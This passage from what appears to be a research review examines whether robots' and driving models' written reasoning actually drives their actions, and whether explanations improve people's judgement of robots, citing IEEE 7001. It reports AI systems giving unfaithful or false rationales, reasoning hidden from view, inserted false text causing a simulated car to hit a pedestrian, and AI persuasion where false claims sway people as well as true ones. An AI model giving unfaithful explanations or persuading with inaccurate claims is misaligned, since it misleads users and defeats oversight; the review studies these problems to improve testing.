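Such a car is easier to explain but also easier to mislead. The researchers placed a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted a false statement that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, whereas it always stopped without the inserted text. It crashed in three of four trials when the pedestrian was in the middle of the lane, but the false statement had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane. ORION's driving doesn't depend on what its reasoning text means, so it is largely protected from mistakes in that text, but the text also can't explain what it does.

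Alpamayo was trained on footage of real roads, so the simulated scenes were unfamiliar and may have made it rely on the text more than it otherwise would. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the sizes of these effects as upper limits, though they expect the directions to hold. *GridDriver* (2026), which describes a driving model tested on a research vehicle, also reports that changing the language affects the planned path, and that it is still difficult to keep the text true to the scene and self-consistent.

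### Training a car to be consistent

Foutter and colleagues also asked whether a car's reasons improve when its driving does. They compared two versions of an Alpamayo model, one that had learned from examples and one that had then been trained further by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and gets rewards for good ones. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions reasoned substantially differently and whether each trace fitted the scene. The researchers also recorded which version planned the more accurate path.

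Further training improved the car's sideways accuracy most reliably when its reasoning also improved. But the further-trained version often planned a better path when neither version's reasoning trace fitted the scene, and sometimes when its reasoning had got worse. As far as this check could show, better driving didn't depend on better reasoning. Because nobody changed the traces, the check couldn't establish whether the car was using them.

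The researchers then rewarded consistency directly. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, judge pairs of steps in thousands of traces. Its judgments had matched those of the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples. They used the judgments to train a smaller model, Pinocchio, which scored a car's reasoning while the car learned from about 100,000 scenes. The table shows the results on roughly 20,000 scenes from Germany, which the training data didn't include.

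| What the training rewarded | Traces judged consistent | Average path error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond copying examples | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Accurate paths | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reasoning like an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
| Accurate paths and Pinocchio's approval | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio's car was the most consistent, and its path error was only about 4 per cent larger than that of the car rewarded for accuracy alone. However, Gemini supplied the verdicts used to train Pinocchio and also scored the final results, so some of the gain may reflect how Gemini tends to judge. The researchers' argument also implies that a more consistent trace isn't necessarily more faithful.

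They came closer to testing faithfulness by using an image generator to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. A car passed only if it detected the hazard, responded suitably and gave the hazard as its reason. One car failed because it wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but planned to speed up. Pinocchio's car passed in 7.6 per cent of scenes and Alpamayo 1.5 in 4.6 per cent. The researchers describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but with so few scenes it amounts to about five passes against three.

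### Correcting a robot's reasons while it works

If a trace drives a robot's actions, correcting the trace should improve them. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tried this with a program called TRUST. As a robot writes its trace, TRUST estimates whether the finished text will be correct. If that seems unlikely, TRUST steers the robot towards better words, without altering the network that controls it. A separate language model judged which traces were correct.

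The program worked well on Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but its written reasoning was to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted the correct reasoning, the car slowed to a stop. Across 730 traces, TRUST raised the proportion of correct reasoning from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. On the 300 simulated drives that had been hardest for the car, the collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent. Across all 888 drives, the fall was not statistically significant.

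TRUST also corrected the reasoning of DeepThinkVLA, but this hardly changed the robot arm's success rate. The proportion of correct statements about whether the arm was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, while its success rate over 1,509 attempts at household tasks went from 78.9 to 78.3 per cent. The corrected reasoning did affect what the arm did, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

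Karnik and colleagues looked at what the gripper did after the arm wrote that it would grasp or release something. Without TRUST, the fingers moved as stated 9 per cent of the time, moved the opposite way 15 per cent of the time, and otherwise stayed nearly still. Staying still may often be consistent with what the arm wrote, since it can write that it will grasp a pot while still reaching for it. The opposite movements are harder to reconcile with the text. After writing that it would let go, the arm closed its gripper nearly three times as often as it opened it.

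They also replaced all of the arm's text in 100 attempts. The arm succeeded 86 per cent of the time with its own reasoning, 89 per cent with correct reasoning, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with no text. These differences could all be due to chance, and the test was too small to rule out an effect of up to about ten percentage points.

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, studied the same model and found that its text could strongly affect its actions. They used ten tasks set in one simulated scene, so the arm couldn't tell from the image which task to do. Then they changed the objects named in the instruction, so that "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box", for example. When the arm reasoned from the altered instruction, its success rate at the original task fell from 97.3 to 11.5 per cent.

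Next, Trinh and colleagues kept the altered instruction but gave the arm the trace it would have written for the correct instruction. Its success rate rose by 47.8 percentage points to 59.3 per cent, and it improved on all ten tasks. They had predicted that the arm would end up 5 to 15 points below its normal performance, but it was still 38 points below. They inserted the text by a slightly different route from the one the arm normally uses, which may have affected the size of the recovery.

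The main results from the two studies are as follows.

| Study | Robot | Change to the trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnik and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | Corrected during hard drives | Collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% |
| Karnik and colleagues | DeepThinkVLA | Corrected during tasks | Success went from 78.9% to 78.3% |
| Karnik and colleagues | DeepThinkVLA | Removed | Success went from 86% to 91%, possibly by chance |
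| Trinh and colleagues | DeepThinkVLA | Correct trace restored, with the wrong instruction | Success rose from 11.5% to 59.3% |
| Trinh and colleagues | DeepThinkVLA | Wrong objects named, with the correct instruction | Success fell from 97.3% to 76.5% |

The most likely explanation for the different results is that a trace matters most when it contains something the robot can't get elsewhere. In the experiments by Karnik and colleagues, the arm had a correct instruction and could see the scene, so it didn't need its own reasoning. In the recovery experiment, the right goal appeared only in the trace. Trinh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they put wrong object names only in the trace. This lowered the arm's score by about 20 points on the ten tasks that depended on language, but by only 3 to 6 points on three other sets of tasks where the arm could infer more from the scene.

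That doesn't account for everything, because Karnik and colleagues also changed the objects named in the trace in one of their tests and saw no drop in success. Still, this arm probably doesn't follow its text as an argument. Karnik and colleagues summarise the earlier work as showing that the arm is sensitive to the names of objects but not to the order of the steps, to spatial terms or to whether the text is coherent. The object names identify what it should act on, and there is much less evidence that the parts a person would read as its reasons affect what it does.

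### Making a robot keep to its plan

Another approach is to leave the network as it is and reject any movement that doesn't fit the text. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, do this for a simulated robot arm that writes a plan such as "pick up the soup" but may then grasp the cream cheese. Their method has four steps:

1. The robot writes the next part of its plan.
2. It generates up to ten possible sequences of movements and simulates the outcome of each.
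3. A model that can interpret images checks whether each outcome fulfils the plan.
4. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

With this method, the arm succeeded at 94 to 97 per cent of familiar kinds of long tasks. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it did up to 15 per cent better than with earlier methods.

Wu and colleagues call this enforcing faithfulness, by which they mean making what happens match what the plan describes. ORION showed that the two can match well even when the text's meaning has no influence. In Wu and colleagues' method, though, the plan does influence what the robot does, because a different plan would make the checker accept a different sequence, provided the robot had generated one. As with Neufeld and van Berkel's rule-bound taxi, a person could learn why the robot rejected some movements, but not why the network proposed the movements it did.

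The check doesn't show whether the plan was sensible. It also needs a reliable prediction of what each movement will do. The researchers had a simulator for this, but a robot in a kitchen would need a learned model of the kitchen or a detailed digital copy of it.

### Rationales that explain nothing

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that researchers are too quick to say that language models explain human decisions, such as why someone took a gamble. Wang distinguishes predicting a choice, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it, which requires evidence that the account tracks whatever produced or shaped the choice. One program that predicts choices and another that writes believable reasons for them could together pass the usual tests without explaining anything.

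A language model that narrates a robot's log is in much the same position, because it too describes a decision that something else made. By Wang's standard, its answer may have value as a rationale but has none as an explanation, however plausible it is. To claim more, the developers would have to specify what the account is supposed to track and find evidence that the model couldn't have produced just by telling a plausible story. They would also have to limit their claim to the situations they had tested.

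Wang considers the reply that people invent reasons too. In one experiment, participants gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes researchers had secretly switched. Wang answers that psychologists treat people's accounts of their own decisions as evidence that needs checking, which is a reason to check machines' accounts too. Another reply is that a rationale counts as an explanation if it helps someone understand, contest or act on a decision. Wang accepts that users may need such a rationale, but denies that it shows why the decision happened.

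An unfaithful explanation can still help people predict what a robot will do. ORION's text and its path both depend on the same camera images, so a passenger who reads that the car intends to slow down can usually expect it to do so, although the words don't cause the braking. Zerilli, who asks only that stated reasons predict behaviour, might give ORION some credit. But its text was much less reliable about the scene. When a pedestrian was in the car's lane and more than ten metres ahead, ORION mentioned things that weren't there 60 to 72 per cent of the time. An engineer who assumed those mistakes caused bad driving could spend weeks correcting sentences whose meaning had no effect on the car.

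Language models that don't control robots have similar problems. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which hints shifted models' answers by up to 36 per cent, though the models never mentioned the hints in their reasoning. Trinh and colleagues discuss a more hopeful argument from a 2025 study, that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the important steps have to appear in the text, where people can inspect them. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. People also can't assume that DeepThinkVLA's text contains the important steps, because the model did at least as well in its tasks after researchers had deleted the text.

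### How to test a particular robot

These experiments suggest a way to test whether a robot's stated reasons drive what it does. Suppose a delivery robot with a VLA model stops at a crossing and writes, "The light is red, so I will wait." On a closed course or in a simulator, researchers could keep the scene the same and change the text. The table shows what they should expect if the robot acts on the text's meaning, ignores the text, or responds to it without regard to its meaning.

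| What the researchers do | Acts on the meaning | Ignores the text | Responds to words but not their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the same text back | Waits | Waits | Waits |
| Express the same reason in other words | Waits | Waits | May do anything |
| Write "The light is green, so I will cross" | Crosses | Waits | May do anything |
| Shuffle the words of that sentence | Has no clear reason to cross | Waits | Does much the same as before shuffling |
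| Restore the robot's control of the text and turn the light green | Writes a new reason and crosses | May do the same | May do the same |

As the last row shows, all three robots might write sensible things about the light and obey it, so watching a robot in ordinary use isn't enough to tell whether the reasons it gives drive what it does.

A robot that passes this test follows its text, but it may be responding only to the stated decision, such as "I will wait" or "I will cross". To test the reason, the researchers should change only what the text says about the light and let the robot write its own decision. If it still decides to wait after reading that the light is green, the light wasn't its reason for waiting. They should also include scenes in which more than one action would be sensible. When the image leaves only one sensible action, a robot that normally uses its text may appear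 to ignore it.

A narrator needs a different test, because rewriting a description of an action afterwards can't change the action. If the narrator gives a dog as the reason the robot stopped, researchers should repeat the situation without the dog, as the team in the CW-Net trial did when they removed the traffic cone. If the robot still stops, the dog wasn't needed to make it stop, and the narrator's account is probably wrong. One repetition proves little if the robot's behaviour varies, so researchers would need to compare many runs with and without the dog.

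No test result would hold for every situation. Alpamayo 1.5 acted on false text when a pedestrian stood near the kerb but not when a car blocked its lane, so a company could fairly call its robot's reasons faithful only in the kinds of scene it had tested. The company would also have to repeat the tests whenever it retrained the robot, because retraining can change the result. An earlier version of Alpamayo responded to changes in its text only a third to a fifth as strongly as version 1.5.

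## Do explanations make people better judges of a robot?

A faithful explanation may not make the listener better at judging the robot. She may not understand it, or it may be true but not help her decide whether to step off the kerb. An unfaithful explanation can leave her worse off, because she may become more confident about a robot she understands less. Experiments with people can show which of these happens, but the results depend heavily on what the researchers measure.

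### What researchers measure

| Measure | What people do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Rate the explanation as clear, detailed or useful | Whether it was true |
| Felt understanding | Say how well they understand the robot | Whether they do |
| Prediction | Say what the robot will do next | Whether they know why, and could predict it in a new situation |
| Trust | Rate the robot, follow its advice or watch it less closely | Whether the robot deserves it |
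| Calibrated trust | Decide when to rely on robots that differ in reliability | Which part of the explanation helped |
| Joint work | Do a task with the robot | Whether any gain came from better judgement |

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure and perhaps the least informative. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three ways for a robot to explain itself and concluded that the one with the best balance of detail and clarity was most effective. People rated that design above the first design for completeness, sufficient detail, dependability and appropriate information, but only the difference in completeness remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.046). Even that rating is limited evidence, because people can't know what an explanation left out.

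People may not notice their own trust changing. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people play a simple video game while supervising a robot, reasoning that people who trust a robot can pay it less attention. Those who had received an explanation behaved more trustingly at first, but the difference faded over repeated trials. Their survey answers didn't show these changes.

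*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends combining a questionnaire with a measure of behaviour, such as whether people rely on the robot or comply with it. But compliance is only good if the robot is right. Nayyar (2020) suggests that explanations might persuade people to follow a robot out of a building in an emergency, but might also slow them down. If the robot were leading them to a blocked exit, a more persuasive explanation would put them in more danger.

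### Why more trust can be a failure

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how reliable the robot is in a given situation. Suppose two hospital robots tell nurses whether corridors are clear. One is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. The invented figures below show how often nurses accept each robot's reports.

| | Reliable robot | Unreliable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that are correct | 90% | 60% |
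| Reports accepted with no explanation | 75% | 75% |
| Reports accepted after a reassuring explanation | 85% | 85% |
| Reports accepted after an informative explanation | 85% | 65% |

The reassuring explanation raises acceptance by ten percentage points for both robots. This brings the nurses closer to the right level of acceptance for the reliable robot but takes them further from it for the unreliable one, so the average gap between acceptance and reliability stays at 15 points. If the nurses can't tell which reports are wrong, they will accept 34 false reports in every 100 the unreliable robot makes, up from 30. The informative explanation would reduce that to 26.

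With the reliable robot, both explanations raise acceptance to 85 per cent. A researcher can tell them apart only by also giving some participants a robot that is often wrong.

In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) ran an experiment with 160 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person worked with a simulated robot on three missions to search a town of eight buildings. The robot scanned each building first and reported whether it was safe. The person then decided whether to spend time putting on protective gear. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it had to start the search again.

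One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. Some participants heard only the robot's verdict. Others also heard its confidence level, such as 78 per cent, or what each sensor had detected.

The two additions could help in different ways. If the robot says its camera detected no gunmen and the person then finds one, she can infer that the camera is faulty and still rely on the chemical sensor. The confidence figure doesn't show which part is faulty, but it can help her spot particular verdicts that may be wrong. When the camera missed something, its reading could conflict with the other sensors' readings, which lowered the robot's confidence in its mistaken verdict.

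Wang, Pynadath and Hill report that explanations improved trust, team performance and how transparent the robot seemed. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a version of the experiment that added another type of explanation. People who worked with the faulty robot made better decisions when its explanations were better. Those who worked with the perfect robot rated it more highly, but didn't necessarily perform better.

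This is good evidence that an explanation can help people work with an unreliable robot. However, as soon as participants entered each building, they found out whether the robot had been right, so they could check every explanation against the truth. A pedestrian who meets a delivery robot once can't do that. The simulated robot also had only one fault, and reports from its individual sensors made that fault easy to find.

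### What people trust

*Explanations from a Robotic Partner Build Trust on the Robot's Decisions* (Javaid and Estivill-Castro, 2021) describes a study in which 63 people in Australia played Spanish Domino with a Nao robot. In this game, two teams of two try to get rid of their tiles without knowing what anyone else is holding. Three people sat at each table with the robot, one as its partner and two as its opponents, so only 21 of the 63 were on its team.

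At five tables, the group played three matches without explanations. At the other 16, they played two matches, and the robot explained its decisions in a session between them. For example, it might say that it had played a double to block an opponent who had no tiles of a certain suit. At 11 of those 16 tables, it also went over the rules and gave tips.

Trust rose in every group after people played dominoes with the robot, but it rose significantly more where the robot explained itself. Game results did not differ significantly between the groups. Javaid and Estivill-Castro nevertheless conclude that explanations improved team performance, partly because players began to use strategies the robot had demonstrated, such as playing doubles early. That suggests people learned something about the game, but it doesn't show that they could tell the robot's good decisions from its bad ones.

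The trust questionnaire may also have favoured the robot that explained itself. The 14 items included whether the robot gave feedback, provided appropriate information and communicated with people. The explaining robot scored much higher on these items, among others, and would probably have scored higher on them even if it had played badly.

Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *A tale of two explanations*, used a robot that had learned from 64 human demonstrations to open medicine bottles with safety caps. Its planner had learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, and its haptic model chose the next action based on the forces on the gripper. The robot did best when it combined the two.

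Edmonds and colleagues divided 150 people into five groups and showed them videos of one successful and one failed attempt. Four of the groups also saw an explanation. Participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a bottle. Finally, they watched a new attempt on the same bottle, without an explanation, and repeatedly chose the robot's next action from eight options. The group averages come from the paper's supplement.

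| Explanation | Trust | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| The planner's sequence of actions, shown live | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| The forces on the gripper, shown live | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| A written summary at the end | 70.1 | 59.3% |

Every group saw the robot succeed once and fail once, so the increase of about ten points in trust came from the display, not from differences in the robot's performance. The researchers didn't examine whether a rating of 82 was more accurate than one of 72.

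The display of forces did not raise trust significantly, although the haptic model did better than the planner on the bottle with the most difficult cap. Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the components that earn the most trust are not necessarily those that perform best. Their results only partly support this. The planner alone and the haptic model alone did about equally well across all five bottles. The combination did better than either, and the display that showed both also earned the most trust.

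### What people can predict

Edmonds and colleagues treat prediction as a second measure of trust, on the assumption that people trust a robot more if they can predict what it will do. People who read a written summary predicted significantly better than those given no explanation but trusted the robot no more, which casts doubt on that assumption. Their level of trust seems reasonable, since the robot had just failed at one of two attempts. If the researchers had measured only trust, they would have concluded that the summary was useless.

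The prediction test was fairly easy to pass without understanding the robot's reasons. The summary listed the key actions, such as pushing the cap three times and twisting it three times, and participants then watched the robot open the same bottle again. They could have predicted its actions by remembering the order, without knowing that pushing releases the lock. A harder test would have been to ask what the robot would do with an ordinary cap.

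In *HiBRIDGE*, Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) tested prediction in a less orderly situation, a conversation between a robot and two people. The robot decides whether to address one person or both, and whether to ask a question, make a statement, acknowledge a remark, follow it up or give an answer. One version of its neural network decides in stages, and a "flat" version decides all at once.

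The researchers fitted a decision tree, which is a series of simple checks, to the outputs of each network and generated the explanations from the tree. Like LIME's explanations, these describe a simpler copy of the system, so they may not be faithful to the original.

Twenty people watched clips of the robot online and predicted whom it would address next and what kind of remark it would make. Some clips paused just before the robot spoke so that participants could read one of two kinds of explanation for its next decision, with the decision itself hidden. For other clips, they got no explanation. Their predictions were about equally accurate with either kind of explanation and with none.

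Although neither kind of explanation had helped people predict the robot's behaviour, they clearly preferred those from the staged network. When they saw both explanations of the same decision, they chose the staged one 45 times out of 80 and the flat one 23 times. In the other 12 cases they accepted both or neither. Average satisfaction was 3.59 for the staged explanations and 3.34 for the flat ones, but the difference was not significant.

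The study had only 80 guesses with an explanation and 80 without, so it could easily have missed an improvement of ten percentage points. Nigro and colleagues also suggest that the task was inherently hard, because a robot in a conversation often has several sensible things to say. Opening a bottle follows a more regular order, which may be why explanations helped in the bottle study but not in this one.

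### Working together

A robot can also use an explanation to get better help. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that learns from people how to carry a mug of coffee across a table. People guide the arm by hand, and it tries to infer what they care about, such as keeping the mug upright or away from a laptop. But if they concentrate on the mug and forget about the laptop, the robot can't tell whether the laptop matters to them.

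Merker and colleagues represent this problem as

$$P(\tau)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\varphi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

where τ is the path a person demonstrates and φᵢ measures one feature of it, such as its distance from the laptop. θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how carefully they attended to it during the demonstration. If βᵢ is close to zero, changing θᵢ makes almost no difference to the path, so the robot can't learn θᵢ from it.

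The robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, which suggests that the person wasn't controlling them. It then names one, saying for example "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. When it learns from the new demonstrations, it assumes a high β for the feature it named and a low β for the others.

Twelve people each gave demonstrations to a real robot arm under three conditions: after a simple request, after watching the path the robot would currently take, and after hearing an explanation of which feature it was unsure about. The robot's behaviour improved by 0.021 on a normalised scale after the explanation, but got worse by 0.018 after the simple request and by 0.016 after the robot showed its path. The differences between the explanation and the other two conditions were significant.

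However, only the explanation condition used the assumption about which feature people had attended to. When Merker and colleagues applied the same assumption to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. When they left it out, the robot's behaviour got worse even after an explanation. The benefit therefore seems to have come largely from this assumption, and much less from better demonstrations.

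The explanation changed what people paid attention to. Most said they concentrated on the feature the robot had named, whereas those who had watched its path often misidentified the problem. But explanations didn't significantly reduce people's workload. Five participants liked the explanation best, five preferred seeing the path, and two preferred the simple request.

The robot always named the right feature in this study. A mistake could have done harm, because participants seemed to take less care over features the robot didn't mention. If it had named the laptop when it actually needed to learn to keep its distance from people, participants might have concentrated on the laptop and taught the robot even less about keeping its distance.

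### Empty and false explanations

People may respond well simply because the robot offers a reason, whatever the reason is. To test this, researchers need to compare a real explanation with an *empty* one, which sounds like an explanation but gives no information, such as "I stopped because I needed to stop." They also need to compare it with a *false* one, which gives a definite but incorrect reason.

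Few experiments with robots include either. In *Explain yourself! Effects of Explanations in Human-Robot Interaction* (Ambsdorf, Munir and colleagues, 2022), two simulated robots played a board game against each other. One explained its moves and the other only announced them. The announcements help separate the effect of explaining from the effect of talking, but they don't sound like reasons. The generic replies in the ShopWorld study were closer to empty explanations, and the full answers did not produce significantly more trust than those replies.

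Listeners may also judge an explanation by how much it seems to contain. In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020), participants rated their trust in explanations of a robot's route. Limiting explanations to the important parts of the route did little to increase trust, even when participants knew that only those parts mattered. The paper suggests that the longer "naive" explanation seemed better supported because it appeared to contain more information. In the kitchen study, however, irrelevant details made explanations less useful, so a designer who added detail to make an explanation more believable might also make it less useful.

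False explanations need testing more urgently, because a language model attached to a robot can produce them without anyone intending it, and most will be harder to doubt than the cookie robot's story about eating with friends.

### Follow-up questions

Asking questions should help people find what a single explanation leaves out. In the study of Roomie, the home robot, exchanges with several questions improved understanding, and in Tang and colleagues' study, trust rose from round to round. Neither study shows whether people learned to rely on a machine when it was right and to reject its advice when it was wrong.

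In a simulated search-and-rescue task in Minecraft, a person worked with a robot that sometimes departed from the plan. Teams talked more when people had practised asking the robot for explanations than when the robot explained itself automatically, but they didn't perform better or have better shared awareness of the situation.

*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) warns that spoken explanations from language models can be long-winded and disrupt an interaction, especially in a group. It argues for building justified trust without interrupting what people are doing, and notes that experience with a robot can also bring people's expectations into line with its abilities.

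### When a fluent speaker is wrong

Conversation is risky when the robot argues better than the person. The best evidence on how persuasive AI can be is in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again.

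The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They had chosen the policies, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more than they did. When 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have said in their place, the AI still moved opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

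The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could say. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The limit also cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinion moved than the number of accurate claims.

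Listeners were very poor at noticing inaccuracy. The share of a speaker's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that it had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with listeners feeling that they had learned a lot. This is a serious problem for any study that measures understanding by asking people whether they understand.

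These results apply only partly to robots. A robot that speaks aloud loses much of the AI's advantage, because 294 words take about two minutes to say at an ordinary pace. But the slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as coached debating champions, so the slower pace of speech would not by itself make a robot harmless. A robot that sent its explanations to a phone would not be slowed down this way.

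The participants were discussing public policy, whereas someone who asks about a robot can often see part of what happened. She can look if the robot says that the pavement behind it is blocked, but she can't see its map or check whether it detected her, and it would be most likely to explain those things. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue, which is a bad sign for passers-by who know nothing about how the robot works.

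Hackenburg and colleagues also told their AI to persuade, while a robot's developers may tell it only to explain. That difference could disappear if developers train a robot's answers on ratings of trust or satisfaction. The robot might then learn to make more claims, true or not, to get better ratings.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is somewhat reassuring for politics, but less so for someone deciding whether to walk in front of a robot, because she acts on its answer within seconds.

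### How strong the evidence is

Many of these experiments used videos or simulations, which make it easy to show everyone the same behaviour. But viewers risk nothing if they misjudge the robot. A person sharing a corridor with a heavy robot may listen less carefully, or care much more about whether its explanation is true. The domino and coffee studies used real robots, but with only 21 partners in one and 12 participants in the other, they could reliably detect only large effects.

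Most participants also had only brief experience of the robot. Since the effect in Rosenthal and Carter's experiment faded over repeated trials, a short study may exaggerate what explanations do to trust, or miss benefits that take time to appear. Someone who lives with a robot will see many of its explanations turn out right or wrong, and may learn which kinds to believe. Field research such as *When to explain* (2026), on how robots should explain their failures to older adults, is better suited to studying this.

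A more basic weakness is that the researchers usually made sure the explanations were accurate, so the studies show only how people respond to honest ones. Merker and colleagues' robot always named the right feature, and even the faulty scout in Wang, Pynadath and Hill's experiment accurately reported what its sensors had detected.

### Separating understanding from persuasion

An experiment could separate the two by giving people a robot that is wrong in a predictable kind of situation and testing whether they learn when to check it. Suppose a hospital robot inspects supply trolleys and reports whether anything is missing, but its camera misreads labels in bright sunlight. A nurse sees it wrongly report that a trolley is complete, and asks why. She is then given 20 new trolleys, half of them in sunlight, and decides for each whether to accept the robot's report or pay a small amount to check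 the trolley herself.

The researchers would measure

$$J=P(\text{accept}\mid\text{report correct})-P(\text{accept}\mid\text{report wrong})$$

If an explanation only persuades people, both probabilities should rise and *J* should stay about the same. For example, if acceptance rose from 70 to 90 per cent for correct reports and from 50 to 70 per cent for wrong ones, *J* would remain at 20 points. An explanation that helps people understand the robot should increase *J*.

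Different groups would hear different explanations, and the pattern of checking would show whether they had used the content.

| What the robot says about its mistake | If people use the content | If people are only persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Provides the baseline | Provides the baseline |
| Empty: "I said it was complete because I judged it to be complete." | They check as often as the baseline group | They check less everywhere |
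| True: "Sunlight on a label made me misread it." | They check mainly trolleys in sunlight | They check less everywhere |
| False: "The label was on the bottom shelf, where I misread things." | They check mainly bottom shelves | They check less everywhere |

The false explanation matters because people who act on it will make worse decisions than people who heard no explanation. If they also report high trust and a strong sense of understanding, researchers can't rely on those ratings to detect a bad explanation.

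To test the effect of conversation separately, some nurses could ask follow-up questions while others read a transcript of someone else's questions and the robot's answers. Both groups would get the same facts, so a higher *J* among the nurses who asked their own questions would mean that the exchange itself had helped. The researchers should also keep the robot's answers the same length and pace in every group, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that length and pace can determine who wins.

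The nurses could return a month later and hear the robot say that sunlight no longer affects its camera. For one group this would be true, because engineers had repaired the camera. Nurses in that group who had learned to judge the robot should check a few sunlit trolleys, then stop checking if its reports were correct. For a second group, nobody would have repaired the camera, and the nurses would need to notice that the robot was still making mistakes.

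## What technical standards and law require a robot to explain

A company can ignore the research on explanations and sell a robot that answers no questions, unless a rule forbids it. Since 2021, engineers and lawmakers have written several relevant standards and laws. The most detailed are voluntary, and those that bind companies cover much less.

### IEEE 7001 and its levels of transparency

The IEEE, an international association of engineers, published IEEE 7001-2021 on 4 March 2022, according to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022). The standard applies to robots and to software such as medical diagnosis programs. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which covers five groups of people who need transparency: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or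 expert witnesses. Each group has its own transparency scale from 0 to 5.

In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote the levels for users from the August 2021 draft, which they say did not change significantly before publication. The examples in the table are for a home robot.

| Level | What the user gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | |
| 1 | Accessible information about scenarios and how the system works in general | A manual |
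| 2 | Interactive training material | A simulation on a phone |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of what the system has just done | An answer to "Why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of what it does in a given situation | An answer to "What would you do if I fell down?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | A commentary that leaves out what the user already knows |

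In 2021, Winfield and colleagues thought levels 3 and 4 were beyond the state of the art in robotics. A language model can now answer both kinds of question fluently, but its answers may not be true. The standard defines transparency as a transfer of information that is truthful and relevant to the causes of an action. An earlier draft said "honest" instead of "truthful", and Winfield and colleagues explain that false or deceptive information doesn't comply. A system meets a level if it demonstrably has the required property, but they describe no procedure for checking a robot's answers against its decisions.

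### Grading a household robot

The grades below are for a hypothetical home robot that runs on a VLA model, with a language model attached to answer questions from its log. They follow the method Winfield and colleagues used to grade an imaginary robot teddy bear.

| Group | Level | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2, perhaps 3 | It has a manual and a simulation, and answers "why" but not "what if" |
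| Public and bystanders | 2 | It tells visitors that it is a robot and shows where its sensors are, and its maker publishes what data it stores |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | It has a safety certificate, and certifiers can read how its maker validated it |
| Accident investigators | 2 | It records its surroundings and keeps a timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | Its maker has certified quality management and has assessed the ethical risks |

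Level 3 for users is the difficult one to assess. Suppose the robot puts a dirty pan in the cupboard and, when its owner asks why, replies that the pan looked clean. The log records only the camera image and the movement, so the reply may be a guess. An assessor who checked only that the robot answers would award level 3, but taking the word "truthful" seriously would mean first getting evidence from faithfulness tests.

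A robot complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a manual is enough. Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a robot "complies", and want its maker to report a level for each group. They leave the choice of level to an assessment of the ethical risks. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, they require only levels 1 and 2 for users, so a nurse could see that the robot had stopped but couldn't ask it why. They set the requirement this low because the robot has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

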